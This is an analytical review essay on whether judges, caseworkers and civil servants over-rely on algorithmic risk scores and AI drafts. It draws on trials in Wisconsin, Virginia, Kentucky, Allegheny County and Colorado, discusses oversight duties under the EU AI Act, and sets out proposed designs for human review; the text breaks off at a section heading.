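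The commercial tool COMPAS has access to 136 inputs. Its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works, and the secrecy of such tools has led to legal challenges such as *State v. Loomis*. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. Other researchers have matched its accuracy with only two inputs.

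The usual measure of how well a score predicts is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so these tools rank such a pair correctly about two times in three.

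How often a "high risk" label is right depends on the threshold and the base rate as well as the tool's AUC. For example, suppose a tool with an AUC of 0.70 scores 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would reoffend if released. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 150 of the 750 who would not reoffend will flag about 115 of the 250 who would. More than half of the flagged defendants would not have reoffended, so judges who often disagree with such a tool may have good reason to.

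### The Wisconsin trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of a risk score on working judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

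*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The first row of the table gives its main comparison, and the other rows are derived from its counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
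| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time without seeing them, and seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges who received the recommendations followed them. Seeing the recommendations made judges somewhat harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. These changes cancelled out almost exactly, so the PSA's influence does not show in the overall rate of cash bail.

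It is harder to tell whether the PSA reduced mistakes, because nobody knows what defendants who had to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation solves part of this problem, because the groups with and without the PSA should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA give signature bonds to more of these people, they must require cash bail from fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate the change in unnecessary cash bail by comparing the share of each group that received signature bonds and stayed out of trouble.

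In Imai and colleagues' published data, 52.4% of cases without the PSA ended in a signature bond and no new crime, compared with 53.1% of cases with it. This suggests that the PSA reduced unnecessary cash bail by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant change in either type of error for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. A trial of this size could still have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points.

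Following the PSA every time would have produced worse results than the judges' own decisions by most standards. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than judges required it, and following it would have imposed cash bail on many more people who did not need it. For violent crime, the judges' decisions were better even if one unnecessary cash bail counted only about a third as much as one violent crime by a person on a signature bond. For missed court dates, the judges' decisions were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date.

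### Virginia's ticked box

In July 2002, Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who faced jail or prison. If the score put a defendant among the quarter with the lowest risk, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points added for five or more previous incarcerations.

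Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, who were very similar apart from the ticked box. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The box clearly affected sentencing, but judges followed its recommendation in only 44% of cases, and their use of the score seemed to decline over time. One sceptical Virginia judge said, "I also don't go to psychics". Most sentences followed guilty pleas, so these figures also reflect prosecutors' decisions.

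Virginia had hoped to lock up fewer people, but the number did not change. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason for a harsher sentence, although a tick was meant only as a reason for a lighter one. Stevenson and Doleac also found no reliable fall in reoffending.

One reason is that judges overrode the score to spare young people. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 points relative to that of older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the score. A judge may accept the score's prediction of reconviction but think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment, so not all of these overrides should be counted as algorithm aversion.

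Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet it reduced sentences for rape by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political criticism when they were lenient. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove from sentencing records.

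### A recommendation can matter more than a prediction

Kentucky provides a better test of the same idea. Its bail judges already had access to defendants' risk levels when a new policy in June 2011 began recommending against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the policy made no such recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by about 50%.

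The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring, so the recommendation does not explain the whole rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributed a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions near the cutoff to the recommendation alone.

The recommendation increased lenient bail by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without software. Albright argues that recommendations make mistakes less damaging to judges, because a judge who followed one can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime.

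If Albright is right, judges can defer to software without trusting it more than the other evidence. This could harm defendants in the same way as automation bias, though it would not be automation bias in the usual sense. Kentucky's recommendations happened to favour release, but a judge who wants protection from blame would have at least as much reason to follow a recommendation to detain.

Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky policy, found that judges changed how they set bail but gradually returned to their old habits. Albright's data end in 2013, so the two findings are compatible. A recommendation can have a large effect at first and then lose much of its influence as judges get used to it.

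### Whose overrides improve decisions

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges who override a bail algorithm have useful information that it lacks. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where cases are assigned to judges roughly at random. For each judge, they compared the misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, keeping the share released the same. Keeping that share fixed separates skill from leniency, since judges who release more people usually see more misconduct.

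When judges overrode the algorithm, they raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They used the information in the algorithm much as their colleagues did, so their advantage seems to come from other things they noticed. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

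The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful 10% are about six people. That is too few to say confidently what makes a judge good at this, but the poor results of the majority are harder to dismiss.

The Wisconsin trial, in which judges did better than the PSA, made a different comparison from Angelova and colleagues' study, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. In Wisconsin, the PSA recommended cash bail more often than judges required it, so following its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail even if it had ranked defendants better than the judges did. A county could correct this by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations.

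The best-known estimate of what an algorithm could achieve comes from a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a model on past bail cases and used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have reduced crime (here mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges appeared to give too much weight to the current charge, so they released some high-risk people accused of minor offences and detained some low-risk people accused of serious ones.

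These gains depend on judges following the model's recommendations. In a 2019 laboratory study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who saw an algorithm's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but much less accurate than the algorithm alone. The participants were not judges and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the gap may be a different size in courts. Stevenson and Doleac argue that simulations like Kleinberg's overestimate judges' mistakes, because some apparent errors are deliberate leniency towards the young. This objection is strongest for sentencing, because bail law gives judges less room to pursue aims like this, although they may do so anyway.

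### Race and overrides

In Virginia, judges spared about 16% of defendants from jail or prison even though their risk scores were too high for the assessment to recommend it. Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to receive this leniency than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences. Among defendants with low scores, the racial difference was not significant. This pattern looks like selective adherence, with judges following an unfavourable score more often when the defendant was black, but it does not prove this because judges knew things about each case that the researchers did not.

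Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but they could not rule out a moderate increase. In the half of courts where judges responded most to the score, sentences for black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. In Green and Chen's lab study, the algorithm's advice affected participants' predictions differently for high-risk black and white defendants. In Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in bail.

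Forbidding judges to override risk scores would not clearly help. In one simulation of Virginia's courts where judges fully complied with the scores, black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', but this result was weaker under other assumptions about what compliance means. The score leaves out race but includes previous incarceration, employment and marital status, which account for much of the racial gap in scores.

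### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges and should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. Their case is reasonable. Judges often override scores, the trial found only a small shift towards the recommendations, and in Virginia the score's influence weakened over time, whereas it would have strengthened if judges had been growing more dependent on it.

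But judges who override often may still follow the recommendations that are wrong, and bail records seldom reveal this because they don't show what a detained defendant would have done if released. In a Wisconsin trial, when the PSA recommended cash bail, judges required it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they didn't. Since the PSA recommended cash bail too often, some of this increase may be commission errors. The trial found no significant rise in unnecessary bail, but it was too small to rule one out.

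Averages can also hide periods when judges defer strongly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct hardly changed.

Even the claim that risk tools have had modest effects on incarceration is weaker than it looks. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%, and calls this reduction small. If half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, the share would fall to about 39%, a substantial drop of 11 people in every 100. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be much smaller, but these studies are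 poor evidence for a small effect.

The good studies also cover only a few tools, almost all in American courts. The judges in these studies had other information about the case and were free to ignore the score. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an algorithm influences an asylum official who first learns about a claim from a summary, or a police officer whose phone displays an instruction to detain someone.

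### When a language model writes the draft

None of these field studies tested judges who receive a summary or draft ruling from a large language model, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded research on such tools from their review, so this literature has no field evidence on how often judges adopt a faulty draft. The results for risk scores are a poor substitute because a judge can disregard a number with almost no effort, but has to write new reasons after rejecting a draft. A summary may also determine which parts of the file the judge reads closely.

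*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) addresses a different question, how a language model decides a case by itself. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, which varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic, while sympathy influenced the judges.

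In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 decided which of two states' laws applied to a car accident. It chose the legally correct state every time, whereas 61 federal judges had done so only 52% of the time. However, the experiment defined a correct answer strictly. In half of the versions, the law was a flexible standard that arguably left the judges room to choose the other state. The facts were also settled in advance, so nobody had to decide whether a witness was telling the truth.

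If models are this much better at applying settled rules, a judge who defers to one may make fewer legal errors overall. But a lower error rate would not show whether judges catch the model's mistakes. Researchers could test this by giving judges a well-written draft that applies the wrong state's law and counting how many adopt it.

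## Whether caseworkers and civil servants defer to algorithmic advice

Studies of whether caseworkers and civil servants defer to algorithmic advice have mixed results, although one might expect caseworkers to rely on software more than judges do, because they usually decide without lawyers present to challenge a bad score. Some of the best-known results also support narrower conclusions than they seem to.

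### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked Dutch citizens and civil servants to imagine that they sat on a school board and had to choose which one of three teachers to let go after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. About half the participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that human consultants had.

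The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, and in the third experiment she had the best. Participants who let her go had therefore followed the score against the other evidence.

| Participants | Followed an algorithm's score | Followed human experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
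| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens treated the algorithm and the experts almost alike, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the experts. The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it describes the third experiment as supporting the earlier findings "as to automation bias", when the earlier experiments found none.

The third experiment took place weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government. One in three of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The civil servants' wariness of the algorithm is therefore probably largely due to the scandal, and it may fade.

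The experiments compare a machine with a human adviser fairly, but they made the contrary evidence very easy to notice by putting both kinds of information side by side in one small table. Participants had no file to open, so the design could not detect people who follow software because opening the file is too much trouble. It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. Participants had read that the score was 95% accurate and had no such figure for the personnel officer, so some of those who rejected the score may have rejected good advice.

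The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typically Dutch one. Citizens of Dutch descent followed the low score 12.3% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people adhere selectively to both human and algorithmic advice.

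This is weak evidence about algorithms. The Moroccan name raised the rate from 6.2% to 12.9% when experts had supplied the score, but only from 10.6% to 11.6% when an algorithm had. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, so the paper pools them. Even the pooled result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

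Civil servants, by contrast, followed the low score less often for the Moroccan name (5.0%) than for the Dutch one (8.3%). The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly, especially since a government-owned programme ran the survey.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to score each call from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child being placed outside the home reaches 18, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

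The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries returned zeros for families that did have a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. The fault made a rare test possible, because it would have been unethical to show workers false scores about real children on purpose.

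Workers paid attention to the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls. But they did not always follow the score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. Later visits largely supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. A worker who trusted the low scores would have missed many of these families, the most worrying omission error in this job.

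The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Workers investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress this drop, but workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway because of what the caller said, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Nobody can say how many investigations the label caused without knowing how workers would have handled the same calls unlabelled. Below the top of the scale, workers also showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

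Workers may have handled the faulty scores well partly because the fault was easy to see. If the software counts no earlier reports and the file lists six, anyone who opens the file can see that the score is too low. Workers also had the caller's account and the correct records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later might not do as well.

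### What the fall from 20% to 9% measures

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool in 2022 and reported that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points under workers' decisions. It would have been 20 points if the county had investigated every child whom the tool rated high risk and no others.

After the county supplied better data, the team repeated its analysis and reported the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

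| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers with the tool decided much as they had without it and clearly did not adopt its larger disparity, which is good evidence against wholesale deference. But the racial gap barely changed, so it would be wrong to say that the arrangement halved the inequality Black families in Pittsburgh faced.

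A smaller gap also does not prove that the workers' decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% versus 46.5%). With the new data, the workers were more accurate (50.4% versus 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Both analyses measure accuracy by the outcomes the tool predicts, which are not quite what the workers are trying to judge.

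### Using a score without following it

A trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county provides stronger evidence because it randomized which families' scores social workers could see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the trial, which included 4,681 children and ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five people discussed new reports and chose which families to visit. Using the score was optional, and no score triggered an investigation.

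The teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Yet they investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it did, and the total number of investigations stayed the same. Anyone who measured reliance by how often decisions agreed with the scores would conclude that the tool had no effect.

But the children whose scores the teams could see went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), while a broader index of harm just meets it (p = 0.046), so the benefit is likely but not certain. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. The score summarised a family's history and ignored the new allegation, and it seems to have freed the teams to discuss what had changed since the last report. Workers knew the score left out the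 new allegation, so they had a good reason not to treat it as conclusive.

Admissions officers at a selective American university saw an algorithmic score beside each application, along with essays and recommendation letters. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models differed on 14,305 of them. When officers saw the higher score instead of the lower one, an applicant's chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

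The data rule out an average effect much above one percentage point. Even one point would be a large change in these applicants' chances, since only about 4% of them were admitted. The two scores also differed by a single step in nearly half of the disagreements. The experiment is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score. It cannot show whether they would have noticed a badly wrong score, and admissions decisions have no agreed correct answer to check them against.

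### Overseers with nothing else to go on

Sele and Chugunova (2024) got a much more discouraging result in *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. All of them received recommendations from a statistical model or another person, and 184 could adjust them. These 184 adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the least accurate ones. On average, participants who could adjust the recommendations made slightly worse predictions than those who had to accept them.

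Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". But the monitors in this task had no way of knowing when to intervene, because they saw the same nine facts about each student as the model and never learned whether a prediction had been right. If a gifted student has a profile typical of weak ones, the profile will mislead the person as well as the model. The same thing happened when the recommendations came from humans. This is a failure of oversight, but not automation bias in the sense of disregarding available evidence. The finding applies most directly to offices where the reviewer sees only the data that went into the score.

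In a study by the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. They were told that this advice was discriminatory, and their screens showed how much each trait had counted.

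Participants followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion.

That description is fair, but the discriminatory AI still changed who was chosen. Participants slightly favoured women without AI advice, but favoured men when the discriminatory AI advised them. Suppose it recommends the man in 10,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and people follow it 55% of the time. Men would be chosen 5,500 times and women 4,500 times, even though each decision-maker could truthfully say they had overruled the software nearly half the time.

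In later interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published the Commission's summary, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, at least for reviewers who see only the applicant information that the AI has already graded.

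### Why the results differ

The biggest reason these results differ is probably that only some participants could see evidence against the score. Dutch participants had a good written assessment next to the bad score, and Allegheny's workers had the call and the file. Both groups often departed from the score. The Zurich students had no independent information, and their corrections did slightly more harm than good.

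How much discretion staff have also affects whether they defer. In Colorado and in the admissions office, a score was one item in a discussion or a file, and no rule tied a consequence to it. Allegheny's label made declining to investigate harder than investigating. Staff who use RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, click one button to validate its assessment or another to modify it, and never record a judgement of their own. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. In Allegheny, by contrast, workers declined to investigate a third of the calls labelled mandatory.

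Time per case is a plausible cause, but none of these studies isolated it. Colorado's teams had only minutes for each family, but several people shared the work of looking up records. An official working alone might not find a record that contradicts the score in the same time.

Fear of blame may influence caseworkers, as it seems to influence judges. If a hotline worker dismisses a score of 19 and the child dies, the warning is on file, whereas a needless visit to a family seldom makes the news. This would explain why Allegheny's workers corrected low scores more reliably than high ones, though the zeros in the data could also explain it. A benefits caseworker who clears a flagged claimant faces a similar risk, because a later fraud could be traced to that decision, while a wrongly stopped payment first harms the claimant. The survey participants risked no blame, so they may have been more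 willing to reject a score than officials would be at work.

### Asylum officers and machine summaries

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether asylum officers notice errors in machine-written summaries. The studies above are a poor guide because almost all of them concern a score or a grade. A text is harder to set aside than a number, as with judges and draft rulings. The evidence that a summary is wrong may also be one phrase in a long transcript, which is much harder to find than a good written assessment in the next column of a table.

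The usual measures would not work either. A summary recommends nothing, so there is no override to count.

The other gap in the evidence is how experience affects deference. Allegheny's workers had already practised without a score, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that are usually right. Their experiments could not test this because each participant made only one decision. British asylum caseworkers who join now may never learn to navigate a transcript without the summary tool.

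## What makes human review catch machine errors

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in asylum, criminal proceedings and public services as high-risk. Once its rules for these systems apply, Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

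As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

### Who must prevent the bias, and how anyone would prove it

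Article 14 places the duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the agency using the system controls much of what causes the bias. A provider can design a better screen, but it cannot stop an agency from giving each official too many cases. Another article requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier sensibly read this as including a duty to counter automation bias, though the article does not mention the bias.

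They also expect some providers to treat displaying a notice as enough to meet the duty. There is good reason to doubt that a notice would work. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing if a list of warnings accompanied them. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested such warnings in a study of 878 American lay people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their decisions about bail. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and a reward for accuracy, made participants follow the advice less, but participants rejected it more when it was closer to the truth. Judges may react differently, but the results suggest that knowing a system has faults does not help people find them.

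Proving a breach would be hard too. An official who accepts a wrong fraud flag may have deferred to the software, or she may have read the file and misjudged it herself. One decision is seldom enough to tell which happened, and re-running an agency's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think courts will have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, including the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps could reveal deference by an official who accepted 40 flags in 20 minutes, but not by one who read the contrary evidence and deferred anyway.

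An expert also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that legal proceedings have no outside standard for this, because only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can show that the first got it wrong. Their argument is persuasive for a criminal sentence or a finding that an asylum applicant is not credible, but less so for a fact such as a claimant's address, which doesn't depend on what a tribunal decides.

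They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight scheme for automation bias, though they expect little willingness to bear the cost. They thought the Act itself was unlikely to be amended. Lawmakers have since amended other parts of it but left the wording on automation bias unchanged.

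### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot catch the software's errors, though all 41 policies assume they can. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own. In London, for example, police officers using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

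According to Green, the promise of human review makes a doubtful system acceptable. Green's main example is the Wisconsin court, which worried about COMPAS's accuracy but relied on judges' discretion to contain the problem. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about accuracy remain.

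Human oversight also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's first claim is too general. A reviewer does not have to predict better than the software if she has information it lacks. Allegheny County's hotline workers had such information when they corrected scores that were too low. Green mentions that case but treats it as an exception. The claim about legitimacy is plausible but rests on examples. Nobody can say how many agencies would have abandoned their systems if the law had not let them point to a human reviewer.

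Green would still allow human review, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Laux (2026), propose that human review be deliberately designed and measured. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They would have one person review individual outputs, another look for patterns across many cases, and a third enforce the rules. This division makes sense because an analyst with 10,000 files can notice that a model flags women too often, which a caseworker could not tell from one file. But the paper offers a framework without testing it, and they accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some settings.

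### Changing what the reviewer sees

Researchers and agencies have proposed many ways to improve review. The table lists eight, with evidence from the settings closest to legal or administrative decisions.

| Measure | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | Legal: lay people judging criminal cases |
| Explanations | Legal: eight American judges |
| Forced reflection | Near to law: psychiatric decisions about violence risk |
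| Reasons against the recommendation | Elsewhere only |
| Planted errors | Elsewhere only: laboratory tasks and baggage screening |
| Equal paperwork | Elsewhere only: an annotation task |
| More time per case | Elsewhere only: medical and other tasks |
| Publishing override rates | No apparent test |

An official who sees a score first may use it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Officials who record their own judgement before seeing the score should avoid this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 lay people from Spain, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one case, a fictitious AI system contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the system's output, 66.2% were correct, compared with 36.8% of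 those who saw the output first.

The advantage largely disappeared when the first group saw the wrong output and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, 43.2% of them answered correctly, not significantly more than the other group's 34.2%. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 adopted the system's answer, while 32 chose "medium", apparently because the disagreement had made them unsure. A second experiment with 260 people also found no significant difference once both groups had seen the wrong output. Green and Chen's 2019 experiment was more encouraging, since the most accurate participants were those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then predicted again.

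Deciding first may therefore work best if the official cannot change the first judgement unnoticed. In *Believing or doubting*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) describes an arrangement in which the official and the software decide independently and a third party settles disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. Suppose the official is wrong in 20% of yes-or-no cases, the software is wrong in 5%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100 and make the same mistake in one. The third party can correct the errors in the 23 disputed cases, but the agency has to pay for a second review of almost a quarter of its cases.

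Explanations are supposed to help reviewers catch errors by showing why the software reached its result. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested one kind of explanation with eight sitting American judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment. After deciding an invented bail case, each judge saw how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, such as one fewer conviction. This could reveal that a severe recommendation depended on a single old conviction, which the judge might then look into.

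The judges first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood that the facts were hypothetical, they ignored them because their job was to judge the actual defendant, and no decision changed. Coaching did not alter this reaction, but eight judges are too few to show how common it is.

Explanations can also make people trust wrong advice more. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This suggests that an asylum summary should link each sentence to the relevant line of the transcript. Explaining how the language model works would help much less, because the official would still have to search 50 pages.

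Checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt quick acceptance by forcing reviewers to reflect. Tests outside law have found that such measures can reduce over-reliance, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. In the test closest to a legal decision, *AI Watchdog* reports that three such measures did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about violence risk (373 participants), especially among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking. An official who dislikes the exercise can presumably tick the checklist without thinking.

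A more specific approach is to present reasons against the recommendation. Some doctors already have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* cites an earlier experiment as showing that people relied less on AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. A benefits program could do some of this by displaying "payroll shows wages in Leeds this month" beside a flag for living abroad. But it can only display evidence it has, and a language model that missed a phrase when summarising an interview may miss it again when asked for objections.

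### Changing the job

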